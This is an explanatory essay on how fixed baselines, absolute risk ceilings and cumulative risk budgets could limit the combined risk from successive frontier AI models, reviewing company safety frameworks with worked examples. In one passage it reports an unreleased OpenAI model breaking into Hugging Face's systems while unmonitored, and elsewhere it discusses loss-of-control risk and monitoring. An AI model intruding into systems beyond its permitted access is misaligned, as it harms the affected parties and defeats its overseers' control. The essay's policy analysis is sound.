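# Fixed Baselines, Risk Ceilings and Cumulative Risk Budgets for Successive AI Models

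## How a chain of small approvals can add up to a large risk

Fixed baselines, absolute ceilings and cumulative risk budgets are proposed ways of limiting the combined risk from successive frontier AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. After a company releases one, it soon has a more capable successor ready. A common way to decide whether each new model is safe enough is to compare it with what the world already has, and to approve it if it adds little risk. But over a long run of approvals, these small additions may add up to a large risk that nobody ever decided to accept.

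### Who approves a frontier model

An approval here is a decision to continue training a model or to release it. Today developers mostly make that decision themselves, under safety frameworks they write, which are published policies on which capabilities require which safeguards. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR, lists twelve companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

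Most frameworks have two stages. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes them and comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developer first checks whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, meaning a stated ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without further safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where someone wants to build a biological weapon. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The choice of baseline matters most in that last judgement.

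This judgement also involves a good deal of discretion. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for AI research ability. Anthropic (2026) also conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the Risk Reports the company now publishes assess both overall and marginal risk and give its reasons for going ahead. Readers can examine those reasons, but the company still makes the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth version of a framework that the company calls voluntary, suggests that third parties should ideally determine which safety arguments are adequate.

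Regulation has so far left much of this in place. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) sets beside the company frameworks, requires signatories to have "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable systemic risk but lets them set those thresholds themselves. Developers can also rewrite their own rules, and they do not always announce all the changes. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares earlier and later versions of the frameworks, records one developer that announced a new schedule for its risk reports without mentioning that it had dropped an older trigger for a fresh assessment.

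### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that safety engineers usually express risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its likelihood. The calculation is simpler if the harm is fixed, because only the likelihood then varies. For example, the harm could be an event that kills more than 1,000 people, which is one of the criteria for a catastrophe in the UK's National Risk Register. Absolute risk is then the total probability of a stated harm over a stated period. The period matters as much as the harm, since a 1% risk per year is much greater than a 1% risk per decade. The probability also depends on more than the model itself. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, treats it as something that may change whenever the data, computing resources or deployment conditions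 change.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds relative to a stated baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider it generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them, but a comparison can be informative even when neither probability is well known. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate marginal risk. Modellers first estimate each step of a harm scenario, such as a cyberattack, as it would go without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. They then estimate the scenario again with language models in use, and the difference is the marginal risk. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline, because they cannot happen without the AI.

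Under a relative test, a developer approves a model if its marginal risk is small enough. The outcome can depend entirely on the baseline. The options Williams and colleagues list are human performance on the same tasks, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice to two. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed the developers' policies and found them inconsistent about which one applies.

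For a chain of models, it matters most whether the baseline moves. A moving baseline includes each newly released model, so it rises as models come out. A frozen baseline stays at a fixed date, which some company frameworks specify. Even "the present world" is ambiguous as a baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) notes that it is unclear whether a company should count its own existing systems or only its competitors', and whether it should include systems it expects competitors to release. If companies include those expected systems, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

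### Replacement, fresh exposures and a rising level

A series of approvals does not have to add up to anything. Suppose a company withdraws a model and puts an equally risky one in its place. The yearly risk stays where it was, and a hundred such replacements would leave it there. (The chance of a disaster at some point in a decade still exceeds the chance in any one year, but that would be just as true if the company had kept the old model.)

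Something close to replacement can happen even when the old model stays in use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, adds minimal net risk if it merely replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Williams and colleagues consider a company that lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's. For deliberate misuse, they say, this reasoning holds only if bad actors already know of the competitor's risky model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using the two models together. They rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. For instance, a terrorist may well choose the best-known model instead of the most dangerous one, in which case the best-known model's safeguards still make a difference.

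Developers also cannot always withdraw a model. They can take a closed model offline, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) stresses that nobody can effectively recall open weights after release. Earlier open-weight models therefore remain available when a new one is released, and whether the new one adds risk depends on what it lets people do that they could not do before.

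In other cases each approval creates a fresh exposure, a separate chance of something going wrong. If every exposure carries a probability *p* of the harm and the exposures are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* exposures ends in the harm is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Ten independent risks of 1% give a 9.6% chance that at least one occurs, and fifty give a 39.5% chance. The totals are below 10% and 50% because cases in which several occur count only once. Williams and colleagues give the example that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, two such models could double that chance.

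The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that models fail independently. If ten models share the same hidden flaw, so that either all of them fail or none does, the total risk stays at 1%. The total could also exceed the formula's result if several escaped models exchanged code or amplified each other's harmful behaviour, a possibility raised by Williams and colleagues. For accidents such as bad health advice, the number of people exposed to the models matters more than the number of models.

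In the remaining case, each successor replaces the last model and carries a higher yearly risk. A relative test with a moving baseline handles this case worst, which is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a model carries a 0.1% yearly risk of some stated catastrophe, that a developer may approve any successor that is at most 10% riskier than the model before it, and that each successor uses the whole allowance. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

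| Model | Yearly risk | Rise over its predecessor | Rise over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.100% | – | – |
| 1st successor | 0.110% | 10% | 10% |
| 5th successor | 0.161% | 10% | 61% |
| 10th successor | 0.259% | 10% | 159% |
| 20th successor | 0.673% | 10% | 573% |

The tenth successor is 2.6 times as risky as the starting model, even though every successor passed its test. If each successor serves for one year, the chance of the catastrophe over the ten years is about 1.7%, compared with 1.0% if the risk had stayed at its starting level. This pattern, in which total risk grows even though each model passes a relative test, is a ratchet.

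Part of the growth comes from stating the allowance as a percentage. Under the same 10% rule, the first step adds 0.010 percentage points of yearly risk and the tenth adds 0.024, because each increase is calculated from a higher level of risk. Koessler and colleagues want developers to state increases in absolute rather than relative terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Stating the allowance this way, as a fixed 0.01 percentage points per step, would slow the growth, but the tenth successor would still carry twice the original risk.

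The 10% step in the example matches a figure from Raman and colleagues, who give a 10% increase on a single dimension, such as accuracy, as an example of a change that evaluators could detect and still regard as less than significant. They are writing about capability, and risk may not rise at the same rate. A 10% step is also the most that the rule permits, and developers might take much smaller ones. Ten steps of 2% each would raise the risk by only 22%, and better safeguards or better defences in the outside world could make some steps negative.

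A single release can affect cumulative risk differently for each harm. A new model might leave the risk of a biological attack unchanged because an equivalent model is already available, raise the yearly risk of cyberattacks because it is better at them, and add a new chance of losing control because it is a separate system with its own flaws. Estimating the cumulative risk of a series of models therefore requires a separate sum for each harm.

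### The worry about accumulation, and four responses

Several groups published this concern within a few months of each other. In February 2025 Raman and colleagues wrote that taking existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk from AI models overall". "Exponential" is accurate for the example above, since growth by a constant percentage is exponential. They were particularly concerned about open-weight models, and called it a "slippery slope" to base each open-weight release on a comparison with the previous one. Alaga and Chen described an environment in which "each individual model may appear incrementally safe" while the cumulative risks become "unacceptably dangerous".

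In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose own members use relative tests, named this process "risk creep". It acknowledged that many models, each with a marginal increase too small to cross a threshold, "may collectively create significant risk growth over time". The Forum added that an irresponsible company could shift the baseline for everyone with a single risky release. Williams and colleagues treat that sudden shift as a separate danger, a "race to the bottom". They reserve the image of the boiling frog for gradual shifts, where each company reasonably judges its own contribution to be small.

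These arguments follow from the form of the rule, and they hold only if the steps actually raise risk and the baseline then includes that increase. It would take evidence to show whether earlier chains of approvals, in AI or elsewhere, have behaved this way. But if risk were ratcheting up, it is not obvious who would notice. Ziosi and colleagues fear that absolute risk could rise across the industry undetected, and they list keeping risk measurement sensitive to such accumulation as an open problem. Even a developer that carefully added up the risk from its own series of models would see only part of the total, which, as Anthropic notes in its policy, depends on the actions of several developers.

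There are four main positions on what to do. The first is to keep the moving baseline and judge each model against the present world, which in the example lets all ten successors through. The second is to freeze the baseline at a date. With the same 10% allowance, the first successor would then pass, but the second would fail because its risk is 21% above the starting model's. The third is to keep the relative test but add a ceiling on absolute risk that no approval may exceed, however little risk it adds. With a ceiling of 0.2% a year, the eighth successor would fail. The fourth is to set a cumulative risk budget, a fixed total of risk that every approval draws from until nothing is left. This budget covers successive models, whereas the one in *CENTRY* sets limits for the components of a single AI system.

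## The case for judging each model against the present world

Judging each model against the present world is the approach closest to current practice. Williams and colleagues found that, of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) consider, explicitly or implicitly, how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models. The case for this approach starts from the fact that a company controls only its own models, so it should ask what difference its own decision makes.

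### Why a stronger safeguard may achieve nothing

Suppose one company has released the weights of a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and nobody can recall them. A second company has an equally capable model, with filters that block this kind of help. If every potential attacker can just as easily use the first company's model, the filters do not prevent any attacks. They still cost money to build and run, and they sometimes turn away biologists with legitimate questions. The second company might do more good by spending the money on defences against pandemics.

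Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for its most capable training runs, so a competitor without such monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less. Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks openly gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for relaxing safeguards, though companies may well have it in mind. They add that a reputation for safety can win a company customers and staff.

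The second argument is that one developer cannot control total risk. If five developers each contributed 0.2 percentage points to a total yearly risk of 1%, the total would still be 0.8% after one of them shut down. That developer could not comply with a rule to keep the total below 0.5%, but it could always comply with a rule about its own contribution.

Differences are also easier to measure than totals. To estimate the yearly risk of a biological attack, an analyst has to know how many people attempt one and how many of them succeed. To estimate how much a model raises that risk, the analyst only has to compare success rates with and without the model. If 2% of novices complete the necessary steps without it and 3% complete them with it, the model has raised the risk by half, however many people try. (This assumes that the model does not also tempt more people to try.)

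But this argument supports relative tests in general more than it supports a moving baseline. A developer can easily set up a control group that has only internet search. Comparing a model with a competitor's is much harder, because the developer may not know what the competitor's model can do or how well its safeguards work. A relative test also gives only a ratio, and a 50% increase matters far more if the original risk was one in a hundred than if it was one in a million.

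### Anthropic's move from absolute to shared responsibility

Anthropic has relied more and more on this kind of reasoning. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then add little to the overall risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

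In February 2026 Anthropic also changed the general rule. It had previously committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this commitment because of what it called a collective action problem, meaning that no developer can secure a safe outcome by acting alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats this reasoning almost word for word.

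This goes further than the argument about redundant filters. Anthropic claims that its withdrawal could make the world less safe because less careful companies would take its place. This assumes that developers differ in how much risk they create. Anthropic's chief executive defends that assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI.

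Some recent evidence suggests that a leading developer can slow down without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But this does not really test Anthropic's fear about what happens if a careful developer stays behind while competitors with weak safeguards move ahead.

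Anthropic's policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, if a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security roughly at SL4, a demanding level defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

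The policy does put conditions on marginal reasoning. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also:

- compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors;
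- explain how the comparison affected its assessment;
- set out the benefits of continuing;
- report what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must approve it too. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the marginal-risk argument quietly, but they do not cap total risk.

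A stricter standard still applies in two situations, both involving models capable enough to automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay its own until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has such a model with weak safeguards, although that is arguably when the total risk would be highest. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in such cases, but it has not promised to do so.

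### OpenAI's conditions and the other frameworks

OpenAI added a clause on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, then judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

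The last condition would stop two companies that both followed it from responding to each other with ever weaker safeguards. But both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, because the condition limits OpenAI's safeguards only relative to its competitors' and sets no fixed minimum.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments as one of four factors when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Unlike the marginal-risk clause, this step does not require a public acknowledgement, so a competitor's release could influence a decision even if OpenAI never formally used the clause.

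OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which, Constantin notes, dates from December 2023. It was still applying the framework two weeks later, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At the end of September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest published, and it is unclear whether the rewrite will keep the marginal-risk clause.

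The other four companies use looser wording, at least in the versions Williams and colleagues examined in October 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still allowed lower security if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model provides material help beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search, which may or may not include other companies' models.

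Meta's test is the most permissive if read literally. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two models could each give an attacker all the help he needs, neither would reach the threshold, because the attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. They add that Meta also weighs benefits when it decides how to release models below this threshold, which may lead it to use weaker safeguards. Other companies could then point to Meta's models when weakening their own safeguards.

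Other industries also use relative tests. European transport regulators apply GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline also moves, but it never allows risk to rise. The AI clauses, by contrast, allow a small increase in risk and compare a company with its less careful competitors. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest parallel they find is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add little risk, though those laboratories work under strict oversight.

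### What a developer would have to verify

Even if the argument is sound in principle, Williams and colleagues say a developer must establish three things before acting on it. The competitor's model must have the dangerous capability, the competitor's safeguards must be weaker than the developer's, and relaxing the developer's safeguards must not meaningfully increase total risk. None of the companies explains in its framework how it would establish these things.

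Judging capability is difficult even for a model's own developer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards while still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. An outside company has less evidence and may have to rely on a competitor's published results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Companies sometimes evaluate each other's models, which could help.

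Comparing safeguards is no easier. Developers keep some safeguards confidential, and others do not show in a model's behaviour. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well, so lacking a familiar safeguard does not prove that a company's protection is weaker. Williams and colleagues think companies lack rigorous methods for judging even their own safeguards.

The final step requires a definition of a "meaningful" increase, which OpenAI does not give. Anthropic's earlier policy used the word "small", also without a number. After defining this limit, the developer would have to work out which safeguards it could relax, and by how much, without exceeding it. This weakens the claim that marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk, because the developer needs some idea of the total to know whether it has changed.

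Mistakes at these steps are also unlikely to cancel out. A company that overestimates a competitor's model, or underestimates the competitor's safeguards, will be too quick to lower its own safeguards, and commercial pressure pushes it towards both errors. Even without bias, a company with a 90% chance of being right at each of the three steps would be right about all three only 73% of the time, if the errors were independent.

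A defender could reply that strict conditions solve this problem. If OpenAI takes "rigorously confirm" seriously, it will seldom be able to use its clause and will keep its safeguards in doubtful cases. This is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's wording, but it works less well for frameworks that refer to competitors without specifying what evidence a company needs.

### When total risk stays the same

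Suppose a developer knows that a competitor's model is as dangerous as its own and less well protected. The kind of harm determines whether the developer can relax its own safeguards without raising total risk.

Williams and colleagues give reasons to doubt that each of their three conditions (awareness, easy switching and no benefit from combining models) holds for deliberate misuse. Attackers may not know that the competitor's model can help them, because information about dangerous capabilities may not be public. Switching can be hard because an open-weight model may need expensive hardware and some technical skill, whereas anyone can open a popular chatbot. Models also have different strengths, and experiments suggest that attackers can exploit this by combining them.

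An invented example shows how much the first two conditions matter. Of 100 potential attackers, 30 know about a poorly protected model and can run it. The other 70 would only ever use the best-known chatbot. As long as that chatbot's filters work, only 30 people can get help. If its developer removes the filters to match the poorly protected model, all 100 can get help, even though the change adds no capability that wasn't already available.

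The conditions are most likely to hold for expert attackers. A well-funded team probably knows which models are available and has the equipment to run them, so filters on one more model may make little difference to it. The conditions are least likely to hold for novices, the people Anthropic and OpenAI both have in mind in their lower thresholds for biological weapons. The argument for relaxing safeguards is therefore weakest for the threat those thresholds address.

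The harm from accidents, such as a chatbot worsening a user's mental illness, depends on how many people use poorly protected models. If two companies each have 100 million users and one lowers its safeguards to match the other's, the number of people exposed doubles, even though the competitor's safeguards were already that weak. The total would stay the same only if the newly exposed users would otherwise have moved to the competitor. Williams and colleagues think structural risks, which arise from the way AI changes institutions and incentives, might also grow with each additional deployment.

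The case for a moving baseline is even weaker when the danger is that a model acts on its own. An attacker may need only one dangerous model, so a second can be redundant, but each poorly controlled model is a separate source of danger. In July 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. Monitoring might have caught the intrusion early, and it would have been just as valuable if no other company had monitored its models.

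### Three developers with small shares of a large risk

An extra developer does add little to the kind of loss-of-control risk where a single failure would kill everyone, because a second failure cannot make the outcome worse. But marginal risk is a poor guide to the size of the problem in this case, as another invented example shows.

Suppose three developers are each trying to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, and each is equally likely to be first. The first system built has a 10% chance of being safe, and a safe system would prevent dangerous ones from being built later. The chance of catastrophe is therefore the chance that at least one developer succeeds, multiplied by 90%.

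| Number of developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 96.0% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

With three developers, the chance of catastrophe is about 89%. If any one of them dropped out, the chance would fall by only 2.9 percentage points, because one of the other two would very probably build the system anyway. Each developer can therefore correctly say that its marginal risk is under 3 points. But the three marginal risks add up to less than 9 points, so about 80 points of the total risk do not appear in any developer's assessment.

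This gap depends on how large the risk is. If each developer had a 1% chance of succeeding instead of 80%, the total risk would be 2.67%, and the three marginal risks would add up to 2.65 points. Marginal risks are therefore a fair guide when the danger is small but very misleading when it is large. They also shrink as the developers' methods become more similar. If the methods were so similar that all three developers would succeed or fail together, the total risk would be 72% and each developer's marginal risk would be zero.

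Defenders of the moving baseline can accept all this arithmetic. The figure of 2.9 points still correctly answers the question each developer faces, which is how the risk would change if it alone withdrew. Withdrawing could even raise the risk. Suppose one of the three developers has a 30% chance of making its system safe, while the others still have 10% each. The chance of catastrophe is 82.7% if all three take part and 86.4% if the careful developer leaves. In this example, a developer reduces the risk by taking part if its chance of making a safe system is above about 19%.

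This is Anthropic's argument in numerical form, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the developer really is safer than its competitors, which every developer has an incentive to believe about itself. The second is that its presence doesn't make the others much more careless. If the extra competition cut the other two developers' chance of building a safe system from 10% to about 4%, the benefit of having the careful developer in the race would disappear.

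The more basic objection is that developers have options other than withdrawing alone. If all three stopped, the risk in the example would fall from 89% to zero. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company may be unable to avoid those risks, but all the companies together could, as could a government that can regulate them.

With a risk this high, each developer would presumably prefer to stop if it knew the others would, since its own staff would die in the catastrophe too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each party does best by cooperating as long as the others cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do. Reliable assurance about the others may therefore be enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that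 have strong safeguards fits this description. But it depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which will probably be hard to get given the difficulties of verification.

A similar problem arises in law when a harm has several sufficient causes. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mining company can say that he would have become ill even if he had never worked at its mine. Some courts would still hold every company liable for failing to protect him. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI developers could face similar claims if several models contributed to the same harm, particularly if a developer had recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards.

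A relative test also limits how much risk each release can add, but not how quickly those increases accumulate. A developer whose next model is 21% riskier than its last would fail a test that allows 10%, but it could pass by releasing two models that are each 10% riskier than the one before. Competition makes the total grow faster. If ten companies each raised total risk by 1% in the same month, it would grow by about 10%. A defender of the relative test could propose limiting how much risk may grow in a year, however many models are released. But risk would then have to be compared with its level at the start of the year, so the baseline would have to stay fixed for at least that long.

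## The case for freezing the baseline at a date

A baseline that stays fixed for a year could also stay fixed for longer. If developers freeze it at 2021, for example, any risk that models have added since then still counts toward the difference from the baseline when the next model comes up for approval.

A developer that measures every release from the same starting model gains nothing by splitting one large step into several small ones. In the ten-model example, the limit is 0.110% a year, 10% above the starting model, so the second successor fails at 0.121%. If better safeguards bring its risk down to 0.110%, the developer can release it, along with later models that stay within the limit.

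A fixed allowance over a frozen baseline therefore works much like a ceiling on absolute risk. But the developer only has to show that the risk has risen by no more than a tenth, without having to know that it started at 0.1% a year.

Freezing the baseline doesn't stop every kind of risk accumulation. Suppose ten companies each release a model that, by itself, would raise the risk by 5% over its 2021 level. All ten models pass a test that allows a 10% increase, yet together they could raise the risk by about 50%. To prevent this, each company would have to compare the world of 2021 with a world containing all the models released since, including those of its competitors. Comparing the world of 2021 with one that adds only the model being tested is adequate for a single line of successors, since each model can usually do whatever its predecessor could, but not where every model is a separate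 source of danger, as with loss of control.

### Alaga and Chen's argument

Alaga and Chen warn about a shift towards post-AI baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. With such a baseline, the estimates developers use to make decisions exclude the risk that available models have already added. Each successive developer can then truthfully report that its model adds little, even though none of their reports includes the total.

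In the ten-model example, the developer of the tenth successor could truthfully report that the model is 10% riskier than its predecessor or 159% riskier than the first model. But someone who reads only the 10% figure cannot work out the 159% figure without all nine earlier reports, and then only if every report used the same method.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. None of these recommendations sets a fixed limit. A developer could follow the first two and still approve a model whose risk is far above the pre-AI baseline, although outsiders could more easily see what it had done. The third is more demanding because a single developer can do little about aggregate risk, so it probably has to involve governments,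 or at least several companies acting together.

Raman and colleagues object to the post-AI baseline because models that lack sufficient safeguards and can cause significant harm are already widespread. They therefore consider it inappropriate to compare a new frontier model with every other model available. Almost any new model would look acceptable next to the worst of them. They suggest standard tools, such as internet searches, as a useful comparison. This is a pre-AI baseline without a date, but only if the search engine doesn't answer questions with a language model, and many now do.

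### Dated baselines in company frameworks

Two developers have written dates into their thresholds. The table lists the clauses in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect a month later. OpenAI sets thresholds at two levels, "High" for models that significantly increase an existing risk and "Critical" for models that create a new kind of threat.

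| Threshold | Fixed reference | What follows if a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons, High | "tools available in 2021" | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Its researchers' "2024 baseline" | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | The speed of progress in 2024 | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
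| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction, lower threshold | "2023-level online resources" | Stronger safeguards against misuse and theft |
| Anthropic, AI research, upper threshold | The average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024 | Security against theft by states, at a minimum |

The biological clause applies to a model that gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the baseline excludes it and the chatbots that followed. If five of them have each brought novices a little closer to a weapon, evaluators will count all of that progress when they test the sixth.

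OpenAI also mentions 2021 at an earlier stage, when it decides which risks its framework should cover. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools, such as those available as of 2021, "without access to frontier AI".

For AI self-improvement, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Measured against the previous model, a 10% gain in researchers' productivity would never amount to an extra engineer, but eight such gains in a row would make them more than twice as productive as in 2024. One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months.

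Anthropic's weapons clause concerns attackers who have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Evaluators compare what these attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that this comparison is "hard to make in practice". It says it wants to measure risk relative to 2023 to understand how much risk current models are creating. This is close to Alaga and Chen's reason for keeping a pre-AI baseline. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the baseline includes ChatGPT, which was an online resource by 2023.

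Anthropic's clause on AI research uses a past rate of progress as its baseline, rather than a set of tools. The company estimates that effective training compute, a measure combining computing power with better methods, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model crosses the threshold if it causes two years of that growth in one year, roughly a thousandfold increase. If the reference period moved forward each year, a gradual acceleration could pass for normal progress every time.

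### Where the dates stop applying

The Frontier Model Forum describes Anthropic's 2023 baseline as one for judging risk before safeguards. OpenAI's 2021 baseline has the same purpose. When the two companies judge whether their safeguards are good enough, they compare with the present instead. At that stage, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' deployments. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools", and it gave no date for that comparison.

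The frozen baseline determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, so a competitor's reckless release could not keep OpenAI's next model below the biological threshold. A moving baseline can still influence how strong those safeguards have to be.

Some thresholds use a baseline with no fixed date. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". If an earlier model has already removed a bottleneck, a developer could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists, so the new model doesn't remove it. Other thresholds don't need a date because they describe an ability without comparing it to a baseline. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, whatever tools that expert already had.

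A dated threshold also gives only a yes-or-no result. Once one model has given novices meaningful help compared with what they could do in 2021, every more capable successor presumably will too, and the test can't distinguish a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it. Risk could grow considerably before a model reached the next threshold. Developers could show these differences by publishing how much each model adds to what people could do in 2021, if experimenters can still recreate that year's conditions.

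OpenAI's dates still appear to be in force, since CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows the company using the Preparedness Framework's levels in November 2026. The 2021 baseline also appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. That document uses the baseline, in almost the same words, to define the second of three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It does not include the 2024 baseline, and its self-improvement tiers compare models with human experts instead. OpenAI says it will also keep using the Preparedness Framework, but the rewrite it announced in August could change either date.

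It is less clear whether Anthropic's 2023 baseline still binds the company. Anthropic reorganised its policy around Risk Reports in version 3, and version 3.4 no longer has a chapter on capability assessment.

### Counting change from the last full assessment

A developer can also prevent small steps from escaping notice by measuring them from the last model that it assessed in full. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy worked this way. The company first ran a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. It counted a model as notably more capable in either of two cases:

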